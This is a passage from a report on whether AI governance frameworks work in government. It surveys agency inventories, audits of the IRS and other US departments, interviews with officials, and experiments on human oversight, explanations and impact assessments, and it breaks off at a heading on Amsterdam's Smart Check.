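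Dutch organisations can also use the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA), in which a team discusses a system's purpose, data and effects on rights before deciding whether to go ahead. The Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA pilot report* (2024) recommended sharing results between municipalities that use the same algorithm, which would avoid much duplicated work. It also recommended clarifying how the FRAIA relates to the many other assessments officials must do, and exploring whether to align it with the one in the EU AI Act.

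That Act generally requires public bodies that use high-risk AI to assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use, assign competent people to oversee it, and register their use in an EU database. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for most such systems until December 2, 2027, mainly because the technical standards were late (Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026)).

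### Australia's transparency statements

Australia's Policy for the responsible use of AI in government took effect on September 1, 2024. The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the government on technology, wrote it. Each agency had 90 days to name an official accountable for carrying out the policy and six months to publish a transparency statement. The statement covers why the agency uses AI, the broad types of use, how it monitors whether its AI is effective, and what it does to protect the public from harm.

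Unlike the other three countries, Australia has each agency write one statement covering all of its AI. This takes little work and gives readers a quick idea of the agency's general approach. But if an agency stopped someone's payment, she could read the entire statement without learning whether software had flagged her or how well that software worked. Two agencies could also publish nearly identical statements while one used AI to summarise meetings and the other used it to select people for investigation.

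Even these short transparency statements were hard to find, which limits the transparency they provide. In 2025, researchers at the University of Sydney looked for them at 224 agencies and other government bodies. They easily found statements from only 29, and a deeper search brought the total to about 100. That is about 45%, but the compliance rate was higher because the policy did not bind all 224.

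The Digital Transformation Agency also piloted an assurance framework in late 2024. Officials first did a short assessment of a proposed use of AI. If they rated every risk as low, they could stop there. Otherwise they did a full assessment covering fairness, reliability, privacy, transparency and ways to contest a decision. The short assessment saves effort on trivial uses, but it depends heavily on the officials' first impression of the risks.

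The pilot was mainly meant to test whether agencies found the framework workable, and its evidence came from the officials who tried it. That is a sensible way to improve a form, but without a comparison group the pilot could not show whether the assessments made any system safer. The government still went ahead with the general approach. A second version of the policy, in force since December 2025, phases in impact assessments and internal registers for higher-stakes uses.

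### What the designs share

All four governments rely mostly on officials to describe their own systems, and all four had trouble getting them to do it. Outsiders noticed the gaps in each case. The content also resembles that of registers elsewhere. Das and colleagues cite a study of registers across 72 countries, which found that most share a core of descriptive information but rarely request any about appeals, risks or external evaluation. Britain's records and Canada's assessments are better than average because both cover risks.

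People affected by a system have little say in how it is assessed. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a Spanish consumer group's paper on the EU assessments, calls for a way to challenge an assessment's results and to hold an organisation accountable if its system does not live up to them. Canadians can challenge a decision through any existing appeals process. But the April 2023 version of the directive gave them no separate way to argue that a department had scored the system too low, even though the score determines whether a human must make the final decision.

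None of the four governments appears to have measured whether its requirements changed what happens to people. Canada's written rules come closest, because the directive requires departments to publish information on how effectively and efficiently each system meets the programme's objectives. During its third review of the directive, the secretariat said it was developing guidelines on monitoring and reporting (the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*). In September 2025, more than six years after the directive took effect, a government wiki page (GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*) still listed the guidance on reporting effectiveness as "upcoming".

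Even full reporting might cover shorter waiting times for visas and leave out wrongful refusals. A more basic problem is that organisations may not know the results themselves. For about a third of the AI systems in use in the Dutch survey, they did not know whether the system was performing as they had expected.

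## What auditors and interviewers found inside agencies

Auditors can see much that agencies do not publish. GAO and the independent watchdogs inside federal departments, called inspectors general, can read contracts and internal files, ask how many people look after a system, and examine AI that an agency may legally leave out of its public inventory. Researchers who interview public employees lack these powers, but they can promise anonymity, so employees may tell them things they would not tell an auditor.

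At least five audits and evaluations of the IRS's AI appeared between November 2024 and September 2026. That is an unusually large number, and it means readers can follow one agency through a change of administration, new federal rules and deep staff cuts.

### The IRS's internal inventory

In March 2026 GAO published an audit that took nearly two years. Its staff compared the IRS's public and internal AI inventories from 2022 to 2025, read the agency's policies, and interviewed officials in the units that build, buy and oversee AI. The internal inventory listed 126 active uses in June 2025. The IRS had marked 65 of them as sensitive or as research that it did not have to report, so public records could have shown fewer than half.

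GAO contrasts the 126 uses with the 10 the IRS reported in August 2022. The IRS's use of AI grew quickly, but this comparison exaggerates the growth. The 10 come from a list the IRS made for publication, while the 126 include uses it does not publish. The IRS had also started 43 uses before August 2022 that it did not add to its internal inventory until 2023 or later, partly because the federal definition of what to include kept changing. If it had listed them at the time, the 2022 total would have been about 53, and 126 is a little more than double that.

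GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries, about half of the inventory. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly a tenth had no status or stage of development. One entry covered what GAO considered three uses. The IRS had built a tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units then adopted it to pick returns that looked risky. IRS officials said this was a single use because the goals were similar. GAO's view seems better because each use affects different taxpayers and might or might not be high-impact. If the IRS classifies the tool only once, nobody may check whether the newer uses need more safeguards.

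The IRS's AI inventory left out some tools. The agency's criminal investigators had several AI tools for gathering online information, and ID.me, a contractor, used AI (including biometric identification) to verify taxpayers' identities. Officials responsible for the missing tools told GAO that they knew about the IRS's AI rules but had not realised that the rules applied to contracted software. In ID.me's case, they had not known that the company was using AI.

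As of May 2025, the procurement office had no plans to search its existing contracts for AI, although thousands of documents remained unexamined. The IRS already had contract software that could use AI to search their full text, and had listed that software in its AI inventory.

An incomplete inventory also wastes money. Five IRS units had at least six uses of AI between them for extracting data from paper tax forms, with tools bought from different vendors. Officials in the small-business unit said they might have avoided building a tool if they had known sooner that another unit had one for the same tax form. Each unit approved its own AI, and no one was responsible for managing AI investments across the agency.

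GAO made eight recommendations, and the IRS agreed with all of them. They include identifying gaps in AI skills and planning how to fill them, checking the quality of inventory entries, finding existing contracts that involve AI, and reporting on outcomes.

### Oversight after the staff cuts

The Trump administration pushed nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecommunications employees out of the federal government in 2025. The IRS lost about 40% of its IT staff and about 80% of its executives, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds* (2026). IRS officials described to GAO how the cuts affected the teams behind its AI:

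| Part of the IRS | Loss in 2025 | Effect that officials reported or expected |
|---|---|---|
| Research, Applied Analytics and Statistics | 63 people who worked on AI at least part-time | Gaps in skills that could be hard to close |
| AI governance team | More than three-quarters of its staff, including contractors | Suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries |
| Chief Technology Officer's AI team | Half of its staff | Paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI uses |
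| Procurement office | More than 40% of its staff | Delays to new and existing contracts |

Much of the AI oversight that the IRS lost was new. Its 2024 policy put AI uses through a central review that was stricter for riskier systems. The agency suspended these reviews in March 2025 because federal guidance was changing. By May, the governance team was accepting inventory entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. In February 2026 the IRS brought back expert review, but only for high-impact uses.

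The IRS was already struggling to list its AI before the staff cuts, so the cuts can't explain all of these problems. *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* (2024) is an evaluation by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS. In July 2023, the IRS gave the evaluators a list of 33 AI projects, 16 of which they determined were not AI. The next list, in February 2024, had 68 projects. The evaluators received so many different lists that they could not independently establish what AI the IRS had. They attributed this to changing federal guidance and the IRS's efforts to interpret it.

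The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) recommended that the IRS speed up work on its new governance structure, and the IRS agreed. Four months later, the IRS suspended the central reviews. So an agency's agreement with a recommendation is weak evidence that it will make a lasting change.

The cuts may also make the software less accurate. IRS officials told GAO that with fewer enforcement staff, the agency will audit fewer returns and so have less data on which returns were wrong. It may then be unable to retrain its models reliably, for instance after a change in tax law, and may be less able to avoid auditing people who owe nothing more. The IRS might not deploy at least one model meant to choose returns for audit, because there may be no staff to audit them.

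### Tests without records

TIGTA examined the IRS's AI again in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, a report dated September 24, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Programme managers and data scientists told the auditors that they had checked the quality of the data behind the agency's AI. But only one of five uses had any documents describing how staff had tested it, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026).

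The files alone might suggest that nobody had tested four of the systems, while the interviews alone might suggest that all was well. Most likely, the staff did look at the data, but nobody else can tell how thoroughly, or repeat the check when the data change. This is a serious weakness in an agency where so many of the people who worked on AI have left, taking with them whatever they had not written down.

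Managers accepted that better documentation would probably improve their decisions about risk, but TIGTA wrote that they "did not prioritize" it. The auditors recommended a standard procedure for assessing data quality and told the IRS to follow OMB's practices for high-impact AI. The IRS agreed and said it had already carried out the first recommendation and would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses as of November 2026.

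OMB's deadline for those assessments was April 3. Some high-impact systems seem to have stayed in use for months without a finished assessment, unless waivers or pilot exemptions covered them. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) similarly reported that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some of its AI.

### The few audits that looked at results

In most of these audits, the auditors check whether a process exists by looking for an inventory, a policy or a file of test results, and they recommend creating whatever is missing.

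Two other TIGTA reports came closer to measuring what happened to taxpayers. One, published on May 19, 2025, covered the models that help the IRS choose which returns to audit. A high percentage of the resulting audits ended with no change to the tax owed, according to Don't Mess With Taxes, a tax blog.

The no-change rate is a share of the returns examined, not of all correct returns, so it is not a false positive rate. A high rate doesn't show that the AI is worse than the IRS's alternatives, since examiners choosing returns by hand might do no better. But unlike an inventory entry, the rate does measure a burden on taxpayers.

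TIGTA suggested that the IRS use the results of finished examinations to improve the models. This is probably the recommendation to the IRS most likely to help taxpayers directly. It will be harder to follow if the IRS examines fewer returns.

In the other report, on chatbots, TIGTA found the IRS's performance data unreliable, which limited the agency's ability to tell whether the chatbots were working (Bramwell 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*). This could affect a very large number of people. According to GAO, the IRS's chatbots and voice bots handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from about 5 million the year before.

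GAO found a similar gap across the whole inventory. The IRS required staff to report some measures of each model's technical performance, but not what the model achieved. GAO recommended that staff report outcomes, by which it mostly meant contributions to the agency's goals, such as staff time saved by automating a task. That would be an improvement, but the IRS could report all of this and still not know how often its software leads to needless audits.

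### What agencies learn from buying AI

About 80% of the IRS's AI uses involved a contract, so oversight depends heavily on what agencies ask for when they buy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examines 13 purchases: four at the Department of Defense, four at Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs and two at the General Services Administration (GSA). The auditors read 44 contracts and other agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials who worked on them. To choose the defence cases, they went through a classified list of more than 200 AI activities with department officials, which no outside researcher could have done. GAO picked the 13 purchases for variety, so they do not show how common any problem is across government.

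In some of these cases, a company offered AI to an agency that had not set specific requirements for it. Some agencies also bought AI as a service, in which the vendor runs the system and supplies the results. Both arrangements could weaken oversight, because an agency that never wrote down what it needed has little to test the product against, and one that receives only results may not notice when the vendor changes the model.

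GAO's main finding was that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its purchases, such as which contract terms had secured rights to data or required testing. OMB wants agencies to share these lessons through an online repository that GSA develops. But officials at all four agencies, including GSA, said they were not prepared to do so because their policies did not require them to collect the lessons. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed.

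This administrative failing probably puts the government at a disadvantage, because a company that sells to many agencies learns from each negotiation. If an official at Veterans Affairs wins the right to test a vendor's model, her counterpart at Homeland Security may never hear about it and may sign a contract without that right.

### Defense, Homeland Security and Agriculture

The Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. In 2022 it published a plan for putting them into practice. The plan has 64 "lines of effort", such as developing tools and guidance, and assigns each to particular offices. A central office under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer writes the guidance. The military services and defence agencies carry it out, and have to find the staff and money themselves. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

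In October 2026 GAO reported that the central office had supported this work since 2022 but had problems with collaboration and staffing. It recommended that the office define the roles and responsibilities in its forum for resolving responsible AI issues, and how often the forum should meet. The department had left these basic matters unsettled four years into its plan. GAO also recommended action on the staff shortage.

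The central office may also have lost some influence. It reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when it moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In January 2026 the department adopted a new strategy that puts speed first. GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar issues, which suggests the department had not acted on them.

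By early 2025, Homeland Security had appointed a chief AI officer, assessed its component agencies' inventories and set up working groups. The department's inspector general praised these steps but identified 20 areas that needed improvement, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). A year later, ICE was using Mobile Fortify, its face-matching app, without most of the required safeguards, so the officer and the working groups had evidently not been enough to ensure compliance.

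The Department of Agriculture's inspector general found that the department did not fully meet security and governance requirements for its critical AI systems. Federal auditors said the department had put implementing AI ahead of security controls, MeriTalk reported.

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the department, told a conference in October 2026 that always keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support. "We just don't have the resources anymore", he said, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). He would let AI agents work without a human in the loop only if they had minimal access and the agency had a very good risk management framework and had analysed its networks. Judging by the inspector general's findings, the department may have trouble meeting those conditions.

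Rojas is one official, and he works on IT and security, so his remarks may not apply to decisions about food benefits, for example. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, told the same conference that he favoured keeping humans in the loop. Still, OMB requires human oversight of high-impact AI, and under the rules a department without the staff for it would have to stop using those systems. It might instead assign the reviews to people without time to do them properly, and an auditor checking for an oversight process would probably still find one on paper.

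### What public employees told researchers

People working on machine learning in the public sector described similar difficulties before most of today's frameworks existed. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector Decision-Making*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 of them in five OECD countries. They found that the tools academics were developing to make algorithms fair and transparent did not match the conditions in which these people worked. For example, data that an agency collects for one purpose can gradually change in meaning, which may make a model less accurate without anyone noticing. The researchers saw a need for tools to track such changes, and for ways to explain models to managers and front-line staff as well as engineers.

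*Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews and design exercises with 16 people who help decide whether and how their agencies use AI. Participants' choices depended on their leaders, front-line workers, the law, the companies they hired, and their own assumptions about the affected communities. The study found practical, legal and social barriers to involving more people in the decisions, particularly front-line workers and the public, and participants wanted more practical help with this. A framework that calls for agencies to consult affected communities, as NIST's does, may therefore achieve little if nobody shows officials how.

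For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed fewer than 20 employees across seven US cities. AI often reached these cities without going through the usual purchasing process, which many proposals for responsible AI in government rely on as the point where officials ask vendors hard questions. The employees also described difficulties dealing with colleagues, vendors and the public when they tried to use procurement to govern AI.

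All three studies are small, and people who agree to talk about responsible AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues. The researchers generally could not check what they heard against contracts or test files. The studies are more useful for suggesting why officials skip a step than for estimating how often this happens.

### Why agencies struggle to follow the frameworks

Four explanations come up repeatedly: agencies lack skilled staff, vendors withhold information, nobody has clear authority, and officials are short of time. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

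Audits and interviews both support the explanation that agencies lack the necessary skills. GAO and the inspectors general documented the shortage in the most detail, including staff losses at the IRS and workforce problems at the Department of Defense. The interviews suggest that agencies need more than data scientists. The decision-makers Kawakami and colleagues interviewed wanted help involving caseworkers and the public. Canadian officials told the World Privacy Forum that technical staff may not be equipped to do impact assessments alone, so an agency could fill every technical vacancy and still do them badly.

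Both methods also support the idea that buying AI from outside makes it harder to govern. Some vendors surely withhold information, but secrecy is only part of the problem. IRS officials did not know that ID.me used AI, and the procurement office explained that its contracts focus on the result the agency wants rather than the technology. Asking every vendor whether its product uses AI may be part of the answer. OMB has since told agencies to require vendors to disclose this when appropriate.

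Audits and interviews also provide good evidence of unclear authority. No one at the IRS managed AI across the agency, and the Department of Defense had not settled the roles in its own forum. In the interviews, people nominally in charge of AI decisions said they depended on leaders, lawyers and vendors. Naming a chief AI officer does not solve this if other officials control the budget, contracts and staff.

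Lack of time is the hardest explanation to assess because it is difficult to separate from a lack of staff or a decision to put other work first. The IRS's governance team had too few people to review every inventory entry. But IRS officials also told GAO that the agency's approach to oversight had always prioritised innovation and speed, and TIGTA found that managers had not made documenting their data checks a priority. If managers are choosing speed over documentation, giving them more staff might mostly lead to more AI without filling the gaps in the records.

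## Experiments on individual safeguards

Audits and interviews show that agencies often skip safeguards, but they reveal little about how well a safeguard works when an agency carries it out. Researchers can test that by randomly assigning people to work with or without the safeguard. The two groups should then be alike in other respects, so a difference in their decisions probably comes from the safeguard. The drawback is that participants usually spend about an hour on an invented case, and nobody loses a benefit because of their mistakes.

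### Whether people catch the software's mistakes

Most frameworks count on a person to notice when the software is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found evidence suggesting that people can't do what the policies ask of them. He argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, which creates a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm.

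Several experiments offer evidence on the first claim, which is about what people can do. The second is about politics and would be hard to test in a laboratory.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large one, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. It had three stages:

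1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, and they decided how much of a small loan to pay back.
2. The researchers trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and a "fair" version left them out.
3. That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

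The software graded each applicant and showed how much each characteristic had contributed to the grade. The researchers told participants which kind of software they had, and warned those with the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not detectably change how much people relied on the software, since they were as likely to follow the generic version as the fair one. Without AI, their choices favoured women and Germans. With the fair version, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the people using it discriminated against women and Italians. Oversight by experienced professionals therefore did not stop biased software from changing who got the job or the loan.

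Still, these professionals often departed from the software's advice. Even when it graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever version of the software they had. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair software to suit their own preferences. That is true in a sense, but those preferences had about as much influence on people who had no AI. The software's biases seem to have added to those the participants already had.

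The experiment is a rather harsh test of oversight. Participants saw only the characteristics that the software had used, so they could not notice anything it had missed, which is much of the reason for having a human review a case. They were also paid for picking good performers, not for preventing discrimination. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants said they wanted feedback on how decisions had turned out and clearer guidance on when to override. They also put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. The results support the conclusion of the EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the work for the Commission, that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

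### When oversight works better

Research on courts has produced similar findings, with one encouraging exception. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of studies on AI and judges, describes a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another laboratory study, by Green and Chen (2019), advice made people more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the algorithm alone, so their departures from its advice must on balance have made the predictions worse. The review also describes research in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations, apparently by using information that the algorithm lacked.

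Experience also seems to help people catch an algorithm's mistakes. *Will Algorithms Blind People* (2020) reports an experiment on government decision-making in which algorithms helped people make more correct decisions. Explanations helped participants who had experience of the work to detect wrong suggestions, though even they missed some.

Green's first claim is therefore probably a little too strong if he means that people can never oversee an algorithm well. A benefits agency would have a better chance of doing so if senior caseworkers phoned each claimant before deciding, because they could learn things that were not in the data. These calls would be expensive, and some federal officials already say they lack the staff for human review.

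Many agencies would save money by sending reviewers only the cases the software is unsure about. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a small exploratory test of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight then depends on which outputs the reviewers see as well as how competent they are. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and sends the 200 it is least sure about to a caseworker. Those 200 contain 50 of the errors, and she catches 40 of them. Her 80% catch rate looks good, but 60 of the 100 errors still go through, including 50 she never saw. The test covered one model and one task and did not observe any reviewers' decisions, so it can't show how large this problem is in practice.

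It can also be hard to tell afterwards whether a reviewer did her job. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines the European Union's rule that people must oversee high-risk AI. Showing that a reviewer relied too heavily on the software requires knowing what the right decision was. In hiring, there may be no agreed answer, because a reviewer protecting applicants' rights need not accept the software provider's statistical definition of fairness.

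Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight." An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of human review works. It could go ahead only after the public had reviewed and approved the plan. The experiments support requiring this evidence, since oversight works better in some conditions than in others. Neither OMB's rules nor Canada's directive requires an agency to test whether its reviewers notice mistakes. An agency could do that fairly cheaply by slipping cases with known errors into the reviewers' normal work.

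### Explanations and public trust

Transparency rules are partly meant to help people trust government decisions. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University tested whether they do. He separated access from explanation, which frameworks often combine under transparency. Access means that outsiders can inspect the algorithm, and explanation means that the person affected learns why it produced a particular result. Participants read about either a refused visa, where the official has little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where the official has more.

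Explanation increased trust more than access did, and some of the extra trust extended to the human official. The effects were not consistent across the two scenarios, so an agency could not assume that what reassures visa applicants would reassure benefit claimants.

*A Replication of “Explaining Why the Computer Says No”* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025), a later study in China, again found that explanations increased trust, but it also found that access mattered. FORRT's online atlas of replications therefore lists the outcome as mixed (*Explaining Why the Computer Says No*).

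It is less clear that the content of an explanation matters. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, with 717 and 1,005 participants, in which explanations of any form increased trust and trusting behaviour. The researchers suggest that people may be responding to the effort the government has made, whatever the explanation contains.

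If so, an explanation could make people trust a bad decision. Suppose a benefits agency stops 300 payments, 100 of them wrongly. With no explanation, 40 of those 100 people appeal. If the agency sends a courteous letter about its advanced fraud detection, only 25 appeal. A survey would show that trust had risen, but 15 more people would be going without money the agency owes them. If the letter instead named the payroll record behind the decision, these claimants could see that the record belonged to someone else. Then 60 of the 100 might appeal, and trust in the software might well fall.

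Trust is therefore a poor measure of whether transparency works. A better measure is whether transparency makes people more likely to challenge wrong decisions and less likely to challenge correct ones. None of these three studies measured that. Officials, like claimants, risk trusting a wrong output because it comes with an explanation. Green discusses studies in which explanations increased people's trust in incorrect algorithmic advice.

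### Codes of ethics

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) is an older experiment on the simplest part of any framework, the statement of principles. It used the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, which introduced the code in 1972 and updated it in 2018. The participants, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, were given 11 short dilemmas, mostly based on problems that developers had posted online. All participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

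The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cheated emissions tests. Of the professionals who saw the code, 21 of 49 (43%) said they would build the cheating software, compared with 21 of 56 (38%) in the control group.

This is fair evidence against a large effect but weak evidence against a small one. By a rough calculation, a test with groups this size would reliably detect an effect only if the code changed the answers of at least about 27 in every 100 professionals. The control group had also just read that ethics mattered to their new employer, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one rather than with no guidance. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had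 a code, and others found no effect.

Nineteen students in the study mentioned that they recognised the Volkswagen story, and none of them would build the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not randomise who knew the story, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. But McNamara and colleagues suggested that real examples might influence developers more than principles do.

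### Impact assessments and checklists

A more recent experiment tested a similar idea on impact assessments. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) first observed about 22 hours of meetings at a technology organisation that was introducing responsible AI templates. Staff mostly ignored the templates. One data scientist skipped the sections on fairness and validation, and one team filled in its templates afterwards to show clients it had complied.

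The researchers then wrote software that produces "sticky stories", short, vivid accounts of how a person's own AI project could cause unexpected harm. In one example, maintenance software keeps putting off repairs to a building's accessible lift because few people use it, and the one disabled employee who depends on the lift gets trapped inside.

They recruited 29 practitioners, mostly people with no particular interest in responsible AI, to fill in two sections of Microsoft's impact assessment for their own projects. Everyone did the first section without stories. For the second, some people got two ordinary AI-written stories about possible harms and others got two sticky ones:

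| | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on first section (no stories) | 7.5 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Average time on second section | 8.3 minutes | 16.6 minutes |
| Harms listed in first section | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms listed in second section | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The sticky stories held people's attention. Nahar and colleagues write that participants spent ten times more time identifying harms, but this seems to describe the increase in time rather than the total. In total, people with sticky stories spent twice as long on the second section as people with ordinary ones. Participants were thinking aloud in front of a researcher, which may have made them more thorough than they would be at work.

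The researchers counted the harms people listed and sorted them into categories. These counts measure output and don't show whether the extra harms were likely or whether anyone changed a system because of them. Some of the stories were also too dramatic to seem relevant. The result still matters for frameworks because it suggests that people can give quite different answers on the same form depending on what they read just before filling it in.

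In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested whether AI could help teams with impact assessments. They ran ten workshops with 54 participants. Six teams listed the benefits, risks and possible safeguards of a companion chatbot, and four did the same for software that allocates kidneys for transplant. Half of the teams working on each system could ask an AI tool for hints, help with grouping ideas, and examples of real incidents.

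For the chatbot, the teams with AI produced 48% more ideas, and raters found their risks more plausible and more severe. For the kidney software, the teams with AI listed 46 risks and the teams without it listed 42, with no significant difference in plausibility or severity. But the teams with AI proposed twice as many safeguards (59 against 29), which raters thought slightly more effective. AI therefore seems to have helped less where the subject was specialised, as it often is in government.

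There were only three teams on each side for the chatbot and two for the kidney software, so one unusually good team could account for much of the difference. The raters worked in law or AI engineering and may not have known much about transplants either. The researchers noticed that people's ideas were more often about long-term effects on society, while the AI's were mostly about the limits of the model. An agency that let AI write the whole assessment might lose some of the most useful parts.

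Among the teams assessing the chatbot, those that worked with AI also finished less anxious, more confident in their ability to assess risks, and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend. Some of this confidence may have been justified, because they had listed more risks than the other teams and more ways to deal with them. But nobody had made the chatbot safer. This looks a little like the false security that Green worries about, because a thorough assessment can reassure the people who wrote it before anyone acts on it.

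*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) found that a short card summarising the risks and benefits of an AI use helped both ordinary readers and people who already knew impact assessments well. A card like this could make a published assessment more useful to claimants, who are unlikely to read a long questionnaire.

### A simulated test of the whole AI RMF

No experiment described so far tests a complete framework. Simons and Broniatowski come closest in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026), but their experiment had no human participants. They gave the AI RMF to a language model, GPT-5.5, and had it play four people at a private lender: a top executive, a line executive, a middle manager and the owner of the AI system. In each response, the model dealt with one of three problems in either a conventional model that scores loan risk or an AI "copilot" that helps staff assess applications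 and write up their reasons. They collected five responses for each combination of role, problem and system, for a total of 120.

A language model then scored each of the 120 responses in three steps. All of them turned the AI RMF into sensible local tasks for the role. Only 57 created what Simons and Broniatowski call governance value, meaning that the work would help the organisation see a problem, decide about it or correct it. Only 22 also included a plausible way to reduce risk.

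Authority had the largest effect on governance value. All 30 of the top executive's responses created governance value, as did 18 of the line executive's, 6 of the middle manager's and 3 of the system owner's. The system owner could set up monitoring and write reports, but often had no way to reach anyone who could pause the system or pay for changes. Auditors found a similar lack of clear authority at the IRS.

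The type of system mattered more for risk reduction:

| Problem | Scoring model: governance value | Scoring model: risk reduction | Copilot: governance value | Copilot: risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reasons for refusing a borderline loan | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Apparent disparity affecting a protected group | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Staff relying too much on the AI | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
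| Total | 27 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

A scoring model has thresholds and error rates that managers can adjust. A copilot's risks come largely from how people use it. Staff may, for example, gradually let it frame their judgement of an applicant, and managers may notice this but have no obvious setting to change. If the same is true in government, the AI RMF would be more helpful for a fraud score than for the office assistants that many agencies have recently adopted.

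These numbers don't measure how often real organisations succeed, and Simons and Broniatowski state that they were not trying to predict what real managers would do. The differences between roles are highly statistically significant, but this only means that GPT-5.5 would probably show the same pattern if someone repeated the experiment.

The effect of authority is also partly built into the scoring. To get full marks for moving work through the organisation, a response had to reach someone with the power to act, and the scores for governance value followed those marks exactly. A model told it is a top executive will meet that condition easily. Simons and Broniatowski argue that the test was, if anything, too easy, because the simulated staff knew who could decide what, and real staff often don't. But real middle managers can also do things the model couldn't, such as call a colleague in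 the legal department or wait for a better moment to raise a problem.

The simulation is more useful as a source of ideas to test on people. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that NIST's guidance should link each activity to the decision it is meant to improve and to someone with the authority to make that decision. Before its next fairness test, for example, a benefits agency could name the manager who will receive the result and state what she can do about it. Trying this would take few resources, but no human or simulated participant in the study worked with guidance written that way, so whether it would help is still a guess.

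## Deployed systems whose results were measured

A few public bodies have measured what their software did in real use, and some also recorded the safeguards they applied. The most detailed record is of Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation and then abandoned.

Measured results can be evidence about a system or about a framework, and the two are easy to confuse. An evaluator judges a system by comparing it with whatever the agency would otherwise have used, usually its own staff. Evaluating a framework requires comparing the system with the one the agency would have run without the framework's safeguards.

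Suppose caseworkers wrongly investigate 40 of every 1,000 honest applicants. Using a model built without safeguards would raise that number to 90, and bias tests and corrections would reduce it to 60. The corrected model still leads to 20 more wrongful investigations per 1,000 than the caseworkers' decisions do, but the framework's safeguards prevent 30. An evaluator who compared only the caseworkers with the corrected model might conclude that the framework had failed.

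### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

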